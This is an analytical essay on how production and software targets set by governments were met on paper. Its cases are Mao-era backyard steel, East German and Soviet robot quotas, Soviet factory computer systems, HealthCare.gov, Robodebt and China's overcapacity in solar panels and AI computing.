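The hot iron also absorbs carbon, until it contains around 4%. This makes pig iron easy to cast into a pot but too brittle to hammer into a blade. Steel usually has well under 1% carbon, so a steelworks has to burn off the excess in another furnace. Even a perfectly run village blast furnace could not make steel on its own.

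Sulphur was a harder problem to fix. Mineral coal contains a lot of sulphur, which the iron absorbs. A mixture of iron and iron sulphide melts at just under 1,000°C, below the temperature at which mills roll steel, so thin liquid films form between the crystals and the red-hot metal cracks. Wagner notes that the small furnaces that burned mineral coal mostly made high-sulphur iron, which foundries could cast but nobody could turn into usable steel. Charcoal contains very little sulphur, but making it meant felling trees. The Association for Asian Studies essay puts the loss at 10% or more of China's forests.

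Small furnaces also lose heat quickly, because they have more wall for each cubic metre inside. A furnace of 0.4 cubic metres, the size common in Dabieshan, has five times as much as a 50-cubic-metre furnace of the same shape. Yet smelters there had run such furnaces for generations, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. They judged the fire by sound, smell and colour, which took a long apprenticeship to learn, while tens of millions of new smelters had a few weeks. The skill survived only where production had never stopped, in some of the poorest and most isolated parts of the country.

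Many of the furnaces didn't start from ore. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) describes mud and brick furnaces that melted scrap metal. Households gave up woks, shovels, doorknobs and window frames. Melting a sound iron shovel over coal adds carbon and sulphur, so the village ends up with a lump worth less than the shovel, while the production tally rises by the lump's weight. A rushed unit can therefore have negative value, which the two-task model allows for.

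### How much was unusable

The government announced that China had made about 11 million tonnes of steel in 1958, slightly more than the target. The economists James Kung and Justin Lin estimated in 2003 that backyard furnaces had made 3 million tonnes of it, at least half of which was waste, according to the passage quoted in Econbrowser's *Thinking about The Great Leap Forward*. Without those 3 million tonnes, China would have missed its target by about a quarter. An and colleagues note that the government admitted the furnace metal was of low quality and could meet only "rural requirements", but still included it in national statistics.

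Zhou Enlai's pig-iron figures imply similar proportions. If all the unfit iron came from small furnaces, those furnaces made 8 or 9 million tonnes, about half of it too poor for steelmaking. The unfit iron was roughly a quarter of all the iron China made that year. Zhou was defending the campaign at the time, so the true share is more likely to be higher than lower. However, Wagner thinks much of the "useless" iron that lay rusting for years was probably sound, and went uncollected for lack of transport. The iron was wasted in either case, but a transport shortage needs a different remedy from bad metal.

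Wagner also writes that the backyard phase had no major consequences, which is harder to accept because those weeks fell during the harvest. Kung and Lin found that many communes were so busy with iron that they left crops to rot in the fields. A famine followed. An and colleagues cite estimates of 18 to 30 million premature deaths from 1959 to 1961, and the Association for Asian Studies essay gives a range of 23 to 55 million, with 30 million the figure most often cited. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 61% of the fall in grain output to policies that diverted resources from farming and took too much grain from peasants. The steel drive contributed by taking labour from farming. But the famine is not evidence about the quality of the steel, because the crops would have gone unharvested even if the metal had been flawless.

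The government did try to correct itself. In April 1959 Mao told officials that people had told many lies "owing to pressure from above". In June the government cut that year's steel target from 18 million tonnes to 13 million, after Chen Yun, the party's senior economic planner, had studied what was feasible. In July the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the campaign's errors. Mao had him denounced and replaced, and in January 1960 the Politburo set a new goal of 18.4 million tonnes. Official output in 1960 was more than three times the 1957 figure. In 1961 it fell almost to its pre-campaign level, and by MacroPolo's account it didn't regain its 1959 level until 1971.

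### East Germany's robots: from 1,410 to 45,000

East Germany was chronically short of workers, and its leaders hoped that robots would fill the gap. *Rationalisierungseuphorie und Innovationsschwäche* (Ahrens, 2012) uses company archives to follow the campaign at the Fritz Heckert machine-tool combine, a group of state factories in Karl-Marx-Stadt (now Chemnitz). The combine's research centre had calculated that 25 to 30% of the work in building machine tools was handling, such as loading parts into machines and removing them. In May 1979 the party and government ordered 1,410 freely programmable robots by 1985, which were to save the labour of about 2,600 workers. Heckert's share was 210 robots.

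The combine's director, Rudolf Winter, thought even the first year's quota was too high. In August 1979 he wrote to his minister, Rudi Georgi, that he could probably find a sensible use for only ten of the 20 robots planned for 1980. A robot that loads a machine tool needs a machine that runs on coded instructions, and the combine didn't have enough of those machines. Winter asked for a lower quota. Georgi answered 16 days later that he would allow no reductions, and that the combine should speed up the work and force its suppliers to deliver.

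At the end of 1980 Günter Mittag, the party's economic chief, called for at least 9,000 robots by 1985. At the party congress in April 1981 he asked for 40,000 to 45,000, most of them in 1982 and 1983, with little extra investment. The goal had grown about thirtyfold in under two years.

State inspectors reported in January 1981 that Heckert and a sister combine had assembled all 40 robots the plan required by the end of 1980, although some still lacked parts and only five were in use. The research centre had also sent design drawings to other combines for copying while it was still testing the prototypes. The tests then exposed faults, and engineers had to change robots already in production.

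Three robots, all laboratory models, went into use in Heckert's main plant in honour of the party congress. In August 1981 inspectors found that the robots were available for only 5 to 50% of the planned time. They also reported that robots were unreliable in most of the factories that used them. Ahrens cautions that the inspectors relied on interviews with production plant staff, who had some reason to blame the research centre. Even so, 5% is too low for office politics to explain.

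Bad news was also toned down before it reached senior officials. In January 1981 the directors of the two combines and other experts assessed the robots for their superiors and estimated that replacing a worker with a robot cost about twice as much as in the West. Their draft referred to "arrears" in the use of robots, but the final version changed this to "first experiences".

### How a wider definition met the goal

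Heckert's managers could not have built thousands of programmable robots by 1985. In December 1981 they adopted a plan for 1,970 pieces of "industrial robot technology", a looser term than "industrial robot", with at least 800 of them in use in the combine itself. Engineers were to give each device only the functions its task required. In 1981 the combine had put 45 devices to use, only six of them flexible robots. Reaching 800 meant growing about 18-fold on the loose count, and would have meant growing more than 130-fold if only flexible robots had counted.

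East Germany as a whole counted robots in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization had proposed reserving the term "industrial robot" for machines that people can freely reprogram for different tasks. East German statisticians also counted much simpler devices with few movements, such as an arm that can only carry a part from a rack to a lathe. At the end of 1982 the official count was over 17,000. Under the proposed international definition it was just over 1,000, according to a note written for the head of the state statistics office, so senior officials had both numbers.

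| Quantity | Official East German count | Flexible robots only |
|---|---|---|
| In use, end of 1982 | over 17,000 | just over 1,000 |
| In use by 1985 or 1986 | 60,000 (1985) | 133 per 100,000 industrial workers (1986) |
| Made in 1985 | not comparable | 1,043 |
| Made late in the decade | over 20,000 (1988) | 1,760 (1989) |

The figures for flexible robots made in 1985 and 1989 come from the last statistical yearbook, published after the regime had collapsed. Until then the government could say it had beaten its goal of 45,000 by 15,000.

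Redefining what counts is an attractive way to meet a target because nobody has to invent anything. An inspector who visits the factory will find every device on the list. Officials higher up have a reason not to object, since their own totals depend on the factory's. Whoever sets the target can make redefinition easy by leaving the key term vague, as China's State Council did with "penetration rate" in its AI Plus plan. Outsiders may still notice. West German analysts spotted the robot definition early because they only had to compare two lists of criteria.

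There was also a respectable argument for the simpler machines. A plain loading arm that works all day saves more labour than a programmable arm that works 5% of the time and keeps a repairman busy. Heckert's plan called for simple devices "with high reliability and availability", and the retreat from complex robots may well have improved reliability. But flexible robots were meant to automate the small and medium batches in which East German machine-builders specialised, and to give them a product they could sell with their machines. Ahrens argues that the simpler designs probably closed off those options.

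### The evidence in the programme's favour

By a narrower, comparable definition, East German industry had 133 robots per 100,000 workers in 1986, against 145 in West Germany. The figures come from a 1991 book by Günter Kusch and colleagues, who relied on unpublished data and their own calculations without explaining them further. They are plausible, though. East German industry employed just over three million people, so that rate implies about 4,000 flexible robots. Starting with just over 1,000 at the end of 1982 and adding around 1,000 a year gives about the same number.

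If that is right, the campaign made real progress. In 1978 East German experts had put their country five to ten years behind the leading Western countries in robots, and Ahrens thinks the gap was even larger. By 1986 the gap with West Germany in robots per worker was under 10%. East Germany made 1,043 flexible robots in 1985 alone, which suggests that the original goal of 1,410 was achievable and that the later targets mostly added simpler machines. The comparison is loose, because the 1979 order covered only one ministry and one family of robots.

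The density figure measures how many robots there were but doesn't show what they did, and nobody has comparable data on downtime or performance in the two countries. East Germany also had far fewer numerically controlled machines for the robots to serve, as Winter complained in 1979, and West German observers judged that its robots still cost too much to make. The programme succeeded in starting an industry from almost nothing, but there is little evidence that it raised productivity much.

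### The Soviet robot drive

The Soviet Union ran its own robot campaign in the same years. In *The application of industrial robots in the Soviet engineering industry*, Julian Cooper (1984) called the campaign's scale and pace impressive and conditions favourable in many respects, but found many problems in getting factories to adopt robots and use them effectively.

In December 1983, the Communist Party newspaper Pravda also complained that factories did not install new equipment even when the state offered it, or barely used it, according to *Robotophobia hits Russia* (1983), a Reuters dispatch in The Press. Some factories switched off many functions of their electronically controlled machines and kept the same number of workers to run the mechanical parts by hand. Pravda blamed "robotophobia", a fear of anything new, and wanted the state to force change on the factories.

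Fear may have played a part, but managers had better reasons to keep their workers. A Soviet director who gave up workers when a robot arrived would have had fewer people for the rush at the end of the month. And if Soviet robots were anything like Heckert's first models, keeping the workers was prudent. Pravda's complaint is evidence that the problem existed and was serious enough for the party's own newspaper to admit it. But the newspaper gave no figures, so the complaint doesn't show how common the problem was.

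### Where steel and robots part ways

The steel and robot targets each covered one visible item and left out what made it useful. Pig iron was of little use without a road to a steelworks and a furnace that could refine it, and a robot was of little use without a machine it could load. In both countries, people with the relevant knowledge had said so early. The engineers' conference had tied furnace size to transport in June 1957, and Winter had counted his machines in August 1979.

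China put tens of millions of untrained people to work and melted down tools that they needed. East Germany mostly redirected the time of skilled engineers in an old machine-building region, so its mistakes did far less damage and left more of use behind. Its output of flexible robots was still growing in 1989, while Chinese steel output collapsed within three years.

The two inflated totals would also have needed different checks. The faults in bad steel don't show until someone tests its chemistry or tries to roll it. The East German robots matched the factories' reports, so an auditor could have visited all 60,000 without finding a false entry. To learn that only a small fraction were flexible robots, the auditor would have had to ask what each machine could do.

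## What happened when governments ordered computer systems on a deadline?

Software is harder to inspect than steel or robots, because a program can run every day and still give wrong answers. Governments have ordered large computer systems on political deadlines since the 1960s, and three of these systems have unusually full records: the Soviet Union's automated management systems, the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov, and the Australian welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt. Only the Soviet programme had thousands of implementers reporting their own progress, as a campaign does. In each of the other two cases, one agency was in charge. But the United States and Australia had elections, independent courts and competing software suppliers, so their failures help separate the effects of central planning from those of a political target.

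### Computers for Soviet factories

In 1966 the Soviet government began installing computers to manage the economy at every level, from single factories up to ministries. The idea came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations, whose Soviet enthusiasts had argued since the late 1950s that computers could take over planning for the whole economy. In 1971 a party congress approved a national network to link all the major organisations in the economy, and analysts calculated that it would need about 24,700 computer centres. Later congresses endorsed the network again without setting a date, according to Seligman's *The Great Soviet Computer Screw-Up* (1985), an article in *Fortune*. Officials did count the individual systems installed during each five-year plan.

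Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), which a contractor compiled largely from Soviet journals and newspapers. The table shows its spending figures alongside the savings that the Soviet state claimed, as Seligman reported them.

| Period | Spending on management and control systems (billion rubles) | Official savings (billion rubles) |
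|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1971–75 | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| 1976–80 | 6 | 3.8 (forecast) |
| 1981–85 | 11 (projected) | no figure |

The official savings are smaller than the spending in every period. The comparison is a little unfair, since a system from 1975 could go on saving money for years. But the state's formulas mostly compared a factory's output and unit costs before and after the computer arrived, so the savings could include improvements that had other causes. William McHenry and Seymour Goodman, the American specialists whose research Seligman used, thought the savings were largely fictitious.

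By the end of 1985 Soviet industry had 3,672 enterprise management systems, enough for 8.4% of its roughly 44,000 enterprises. That percentage understates their reach, because about a third of enterprises with more than 500 employees had one. But the CIA's contractor thought the official count probably included some systems that barely functioned.

Factories used the systems mostly for bookkeeping and routine planning. In the 1970s accounting took up 40 to 50% of the calculations. In a 1984 survey in Lithuania, more than 70% of the tasks fell into a category that was roughly accounting. The designers had hoped for more, above all optimisation, in which the computer searches for the best production plan. Of 22 optimisation models for the construction industry, only two had been put to practical use ten years later. Seligman describes enterprises where clerks copied the computer's figures by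 hand onto the ministry's forms.

The machines also stood idle much of the time. N. Moiseyev, deputy director of the Academy of Sciences' computer centre, complained in 1986 that the country had an acute shortage of computers but used its existing stock at less than 50%. His figure covered all Soviet computers, so the figure for factories could be higher or lower.

### Why a manager might prefer a bad computer

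Accurate data could get a Soviet factory manager into trouble. With paper records, managers could hoard supplies and count next month's output early at fairly low risk, because each department kept its own books and nobody could compare them quickly.

Seligman reports that managers were especially wary of database software because it made false production reports easier to detect. Suppose the plan calls for 100 tractors, the factory finishes 95, and the director reports 100. With separate ledgers, the production office records 100, the sales office records 95 some weeks later, and the director makes up the difference in between. An integrated system shows both numbers together on the same day. If the director records the five missing tractors as sold, the factory has to account for money it never received. If he records them as stock, anyone can check by counting the tractors in the warehouse.

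The CIA's contractor listed the advantages of a manual system for managers. Discrepancies came to light late or never, superiors could not ask for unusual reports because producing them took too much labour, and managers could blame wrong figures on the arithmetic. Managers also had to pay workers on days when no materials arrived, and an integrated system could have left a record of wages paid for no work.

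In many sectors, the people who ran the computers earned bonuses based on how many "tasks" their systems performed and how many "subsystems" they had installed. A computer department could therefore earn more by adding small, unconnected programs, which changed management least, than by building one accounting system that shared its data. This suited the director too, since separate programs could hold contradictory figures without anyone noticing.

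Managers who used the systems as intended often gained little. The L'vov television plant had one of the best systems in the country and scheduled supplies to the minute, but its suppliers planned deliveries only to within three or four months, and lost working time barely changed. The Barnaul Radio Factory sent its ministry accurate computer calculations of the materials it needed, and the ministry cut the factory's requests anyway. In the oil industry, specialists computed optimal plans, but workers followed the official targets because their bonuses depended on them. Managers also had little need for the savings, since the state usually covered a factory's losses.

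Some systems succeeded where the rules allowed some flexibility. Barnaul reportedly raised output by 7% with optimal planning. The fishing ministry let trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4% better than the traditional ones, though still 7 to 8% short of the computer's best. Fishing may be an easier case than most because a captain at sea depends less on other people's deliveries.

### Bad machines or bad incentives?

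The machines were poor enough to explain much of the failure. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), computer plants relaxed their quality standards to reach planned output and delivered machines with many defects. In power ministry data for 1977 to 1983, five mainframe models averaged about 200 hours between failures, or one failure every eight days of continuous running. The figures ranged from 53 to 1,030 hours. Seligman also reports that some customers had to supply their own aluminium for the recommended computer-room floor and wait five years for it.

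Even so, the contractor judged that the economic and social setting mattered more than the equipment, partly because by the mid-1980s users no longer named hardware and software as their main concern. That evidence is fairly weak, because Moiseyev was still complaining about quality in 1986.

A comparison within Soviet industry is more persuasive. Process-control systems, which run equipment such as a furnace or a chemical reactor, also depended on Soviet electronics. Between 1981 and 1985 Soviet industry installed about 520 of them a year, compared with 180 management systems. The ministry could not use a furnace controller to check the output a director reported. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers got priority for the cheaper minicomputers and a furnace controller doesn't need a working telephone line to another city. Still, the gap is large and in the direction the incentive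 explanation predicts.

Hardware probably limited these systems in the early years, when factories received machines designed for scientific calculation. As the equipment improved, many managers became more reluctant to adopt the systems. Better computers alone would have produced the same false figures faster. *MIS in Soviet industrial enterprise* (McHenry and Goodman, 1986) similarly describes such systems as inseparable from the social, economic and political arrangements around them.

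### HealthCare.gov: a date that nobody would move

Padded plans and captive customers were not the whole problem, since a computer project in the United States ran into trouble without them. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, required every state to have a website where people could compare and buy insurance, with coverage starting by 1 January 2014. The federal government had to run the site for states that did not build their own, and 36 states used it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the big public health insurance programmes, was given the job and in 2012 set the opening for 1 October 2013.

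The fullest account comes from HHS OIG (2017), the inspector general's office in CMS's parent department, which interviewed 86 people and reviewed thousands of documents. It found no sign that CMS leaders formally discussed a delay. Some staff wrongly believed that the law required the October date, and others feared that a postponement would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. Yet CMS had opened an earlier website, for Medicare's drug benefit, three weeks late.

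Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project, but they didn't reach everyone who needed them. One consulting firm's reports went only to technical staff, and another's only to senior officials. In July 2013, a simple early component for creating accounts missed its launch date, and a week later staff had found 105 defects in it. With two months to go, CMS added 60 people to the 51 already on the project. By then, technical staff were avoiding giving their superiors more bad news, partly because they were busy and partly because they still expected to succeed.

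Officials kept changing the policy rules for HealthCare.gov into 2013, which delayed the programmers. The opening date did not move, so there was less time for testing. The site's parts arrived too late for a full end-to-end test, in which testers do everything a customer would, from creating an account to enrolling in a plan. One contractor told the investigators that it was "suicide not to do it". A CMS technical official instead described the launch itself as a test, with repairs to follow, as CMS had done on earlier programmes.

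The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Healthcare.gov* (2015) that an independent review in September 2013 had identified 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code. The reviewers saw no evidence that anyone was correcting them. Security testing was also incomplete, but four days before the opening, the head of CMS signed a temporary authorisation that allowed the main system to run for six months while testing continued.

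On 26 September, testers found that the site could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. CMS officials asked the hosting company to double the computing capacity within 72 hours, and it did. But the added capacity could offset only a small part of the site's inefficiency. After the launch, CMS discovered that some operations sent over 100 requests to the database where one or two would have been enough, and that each reply was about ten times the ideal size. Together, these faults meant that an operation could move 500 to 1,000 times as much data as it needed to.

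About 250,000 people were on the site at once on 1 October, five times as many as officials had expected. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day. Officials first blamed the traffic, which did overwhelm the system for creating accounts. But the site was also down about 60% of the time in some later weeks of October, and in its own assessment the administration attributed part of that downtime to hundreds of software errors.

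### Repaired in two months, at a price

The repair was quick. On 22 October the government appointed a new manager and brought in engineers from leading technology firms. They worked with the original contractors and fixed the existing code instead of starting again. They also bought monitoring tools, because nobody had a full view of the system. One engineer recalled that the team often learned from CNN that the site was down. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. Around 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrolment period.

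CMS's cost estimate for its six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. GAO told Congress that a replacement contractor's deal, worth $91 million in January 2014, had passed $175 million by June, and important functions were still missing. Costs would have risen somewhat in any case, because CMS added requirements along the way.

The deadline was only partly to blame. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most serious fault, and GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) found that CMS had started work without effective planning or oversight. The second year also shows that a fixed date can be workable. Enrolment reopened on 15 November 2014. That April, managers had cut about half the features they wanted, and on 7 October they stopped all coding except to fix faults found in testing. The site performed much better, though more than a year of repairs must have helped as well.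 CMS had also cut features in 2013, but not until August and September, too late to free much time for testing.

The repair team also had a deadline, 1 December 2013, and met it. Its target was for the site to work smoothly for the vast majority of users, whereas CMS could meet its October deadline simply by switching the site on.

### Robodebt: debts calculated from an average

The software for Australia's Robodebt scheme worked in a narrow sense, and its launch was not a disaster. Australians on unemployment and similar benefits must report their earnings every fortnight, and the government adjusts each payment to match. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, had long compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two differed, a compliance officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. This was slow, and the department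 completed about 20,000 reviews a year.

In its May 2015 budget the government announced welfare compliance measures that it expected to save about A$1.7 billion over five years. Staff could not have saved that much by checking cases individually, so the department automated the checks. A computer compared the records and sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If people did not answer, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and recalculated what they should have received. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. An officer no longer checked the evidence, and former claimants had to prove that they owed nothing.

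An invented claimant, Dana, shows what averaging could do. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, she can receive $520 a fortnight, may earn $100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. For earnings of $y$ in a fortnight, where $y$ is at least $100, her benefit is

$$b(y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 520 - 0.5\,(y - 100)\bigr).$$

Dana works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and claims no benefits. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly receives $520 in benefits for each. The tax office has only her annual income of $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

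| In each fortnight that Dana claimed | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $520 | $70 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850. Dana reported everything truthfully and owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can also err in the claimant's favour. A second person who claims all year and earns $400 in every other fortnight would be entitled to $11,570 under the simplified rules. Averaging treats her earnings as a steady $200, which applies the $100 allowance even in fortnights when she had no work and raises her calculated entitlement to $12,220. So Dana could get a letter about a debt she didn't owe, while someone else could be overpaid by up to $650 and get no letter.

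The method was also unlawful. The law tied each payment to income in that fortnight, which an annual average does not show. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned of the problem in 2014, before the scheme began. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard evidence from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debts.

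When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. That was slightly more than the savings the government had announced in 2015. The government refunded the roughly A$751 million it had collected from some 381,000 people, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

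### Failures that people saw and failures that lasted

| System | What people noticed at once | What stayed hidden | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet management systems, 1966–85 | Breakdowns, missing parts, idle machines | False data and inflated savings | Soviet specialists' complaints in print, and foreign researchers who read them |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Outages within two hours | Faults in eligibility checks and payments to insurers | Users and reporters for the outages, auditors for the rest |
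| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Letters that individuals knew to be wrong | That the method itself was unlawful | Claimants who went to court |

CMS repaired its website within two months, while Robodebt ran for about four years and the Soviet programme for two decades without anyone fixing their main faults. Political openness explains some of the difference. A Soviet factory could not sue its ministry, and Congress held ten hearings on HealthCare.gov before the end of November 2013. But Australia also had an open press, and newspapers were reporting wrong debts by the end of 2016. An ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and suggested improvements without challenging its legality. The royal commission later found that the departments had misled him. Also in 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question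 never reached the level where the tribunal published its decisions. Officials conceded the point in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

Whether officials fix an error seems to depend more on whether it helps them meet their targets than on the form of government. When HealthCare.gov crashed, the government lost enrolments it wanted, so officials had a strong reason to fix it. Robodebt's errors produced the debts needed to meet its savings target, and false entries let a Soviet factory report that it had fulfilled its plan. In the Australian and Soviet cases, the people best placed to find the errors would have had to report worse results if they did.

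HealthCare.gov had errors of both types. While engineers were restoring the public pages, the system behind them could not verify many applicants' details, such as income or citizenship. By February 2014, CMS had not resolved about 2.6 million of 2.9 million such discrepancies. CMS had also postponed the automatic system for paying insurers and was using a manual one, which auditors later found lacked effective controls to catch payment errors. Few customers would have complained about either fault, since neither stopped them from enrolling. Both faults outlasted the outages, though the same agency was responsible for fixing them all.

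Three cases cannot establish a rule, particularly since all three are known for going badly. They do suggest where to look for errors in other software, including the AI tools that governments now use, whose wrong answers can read as smoothly as right ones. People tend to notice crashes, but to find a mistake that helps to meet the target, someone has to check individual cases against evidence from outside the system.

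Such checks can be small. If one in five of the averaged debts had been wrong, an officer who checked 20 random ones against payslips would have had only about a 1% chance of finding no errors ($0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$). The department already employed people who knew how to do this, because checking payslips had been their job before it was automated.

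## Why do campaigns build too much, and is AI computing repeating it?

China has built too many factories in one priority industry after another, even though an idle factory is easier to spot than a false welfare debt. Overcapacity means being able to produce more than buyers will purchase at a price that covers the cost. It can arise without a campaign, as when American telephone companies laid far more optical fibre around 2000 than their customers needed. But a campaign steers hundreds of local governments into the same industry at once and lets them build with money that is only partly their own.

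Yicai, a Chinese business news group, counted the industries that cities named in their development plans for 2026 to 2030. According to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), 212 of 293 prefecture-level cities named new materials, 119 named AI and 113 named chips. Xi Jinping had already complained about such overlap in July 2025, when he asked a party conference whether every province really ought to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, according to Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025).

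Cities can together build too many factories even when each city's choice is sensible on its own. Suppose buyers want 100 million solar panels a year, and 20 cities each finance a factory that can make 10 million, hoping for a tenth of the market. Together the factories can make 200 million. Suppose also that a panel costs 100 yuan to make, including 30 yuan for building the factory. A finished factory will keep producing at any price above 70 yuan, because its owner has already paid the building cost. Private investors would stop adding factories once the price fell below 100 yuan. But if a city covers the building cost with free land and a loan it doesn't expect to get back, a new factory is still worth opening at 71 yuan. Subsidised capacity can therefore keep growing while unsubsidised factories lose money.

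Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes how the money moves. State investment vehicles called guidance funds have 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital. National funds pass money to regional funds, which often pass it to private ones. The national funds can nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials competing for promotion want visible results before their next post, usually within three to five years. These officials often require a company to invest in their area in return for funding, so a company that raises money in four cities may end up with four plants.

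### Solar panels, twice

China's solar industry started as an export business. Shi Zhengrong founded Suntech in 2001 with money from state firms in Wuxi, and sold panels mostly to Europe, where governments guaranteed solar farms a high price for their electricity. After the 2008 financial crisis, Beijing named renewable energy a priority industry. State banks opened credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars, and local governments added cheap land and tax breaks. By 2012 Chinese factories could make considerably more panels than the roughly 30 gigawatts installed worldwide that year.

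European governments were cutting their subsidies by then. Solar panel prices fell from about $1.80 per watt at the start of 2011 to about 70 cents by the end of 2012. The United States and the European Union then imposed duties on Chinese panels. Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013, and its main subsidiary entered bankruptcy within days. In 2012, the city government of Xinyu agreed to help repay a 500 million yuan loan to its biggest solar company, LDK, out of the city budget, but LDK still went bankrupt.

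Beijing ended this first glut mainly by creating buyers. It guaranteed a national price for solar electricity in 2011 and raised its installation targets. By 2013 China was the largest solar market in the world, and the surviving factories had enough orders to use their capacity.

The second glut followed Xi's 2020 pledge that China would become carbon neutral by 2060. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, ran short and reached about 300 yuan per kilogram in 2022, several times what it cost to make. Newcomers rushed in, including a toy maker and a dairy company. By 2024 the world's factories, most of them Chinese, could make about twice as many panels as buyers wanted. The price of polysilicon fell below 40 yuan per kilogram, and panels fell to around 10 cents per watt. Longi, one of the largest producers, lost 8.6 billion yuan in 2024, and five leading companies cut about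 87,000 jobs, nearly a third of their staff.

This time the government could not simply add demand, because China already installed more solar power each year than the rest of the world combined. In July 2025 the party's top economic commission called for an end to disorderly price-cutting and for the orderly closure of outdated plants. Polysilicon makers planned to jointly buy and shut surplus plants. In January 2026 the market regulator warned them not to fix prices or output. The same month, the government announced that it would end tax rebates on panel exports from April. Wang thinks the wider drive against cut-throat competition has achieved little, and reports that many observers doubt the state wants to stop overcapacity, since low prices help spread the technology. Closing a plant also requires a city to give up its factory, and the incentives that led the city to build it remain.

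### Turbines without cables, and a factory without chips

China had a glut of wind turbines around 2010 because it built wind farms faster than the transmission lines to serve them. A 2007 plan required large power companies to have 3% of their generating capacity in renewables other than hydropower by 2010. The target counted installed capacity, regardless of how much electricity it produced. Local governments could approve wind farms below 50 megawatts without asking Beijing, and developers proposed many at 49.5 megawatts. Long transmission lines needed central approval and took years. By the end of 2010 China had put up about 45 gigawatts of turbines, but only about 31 gigawatts were connected to the grid. Even connected farms often had to switch off for lack of lines or buyers, and they wasted about 17% of their potential output in 2012.

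Those turbines mostly did become useful. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, reports that China used 94.3% of the wind power its turbines could have produced in 2025, down from 95.9% in 2024.

Chip investment went wrong in a different way. In 2017 investors with no chipmaking experience set up Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) in Wuhan, with backing from a district government, and promised to spend 128 billion yuan on a factory for advanced chips. They hired a famous former executive of Taiwan's TSMC to run it. In early 2020 the company mortgaged to a bank its newly imported lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon. That summer the district admitted that the money was running out. The district took over the company in November, and the company told its staff to leave the following February, having never sold a chip.

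The same national drive also financed companies that lasted, including SMIC, which Wang lists among the national champions that a state chip fund supported. China ended up with too many chip projects and too few advanced chips, and AI computing now has a similar problem.

### How much AI computing stands idle?

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops (billion billion calculations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). Large technology and telecom companies own much of this capacity, but *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties have beaten some major cities to new investment. Huxiu reports that local governments set themselves goals for money invested, racks installed and peak computing power, none of which measures how much the data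 centres are used.

The economist Sheng Songcheng, formerly head of statistics at China's central bank, warned in August 2026 that many local governments hoped AI infrastructure would replace property as a source of growth. Sheng (2026), in *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, attributes about 35% of the investment to governments and the government-owned companies that finance city projects. He puts average utilisation at AI computing centres at 30%. One centre in an eastern city, with about 1,000 AI chips, had filled under half its racks and used under 40% of the computing power in them, which is less than a fifth of its full capacity. A similar centre in the west used less than 15%.

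Sheng took the 30% figure from an institute run by Inspur, a server maker, and gives no date, sample or method for it. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, repeats the figure without those details and distinguishes five meanings of utilisation, from filled racks to paid orders. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) gives two more estimates. Zhou and Tang's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reports the official number, which is far higher.

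| Figure | Who measured it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 30% | Inspur's AI institute | Average use of computing power at AI centres, method not given |
| Under 30% | A Tencent Cloud manager | Chips working at 0.6 of their rated efficiency, times a load of 0.5 |
| 36.8% in 2025 | CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry | 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion |
| 71.4% in June 2026 | The industry ministry | Racks filled, in computing facilities of every kind |

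These figures can all be true. If 71.4% of racks were full and the chips in them did 42% of the work they could theoretically do, overall utilisation would be 30%. That would not mean that 70% of chips were switched off, because under Tencent's formula a centre whose chips were fully loaded day and night would score only 60%. According to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), 40 to 50% of theoretical performance is a good result for a cluster that trains models. Comparing these figures with factory utilisation is therefore misleading, although the gap is large. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese industry ran at 73.0% of capacity.

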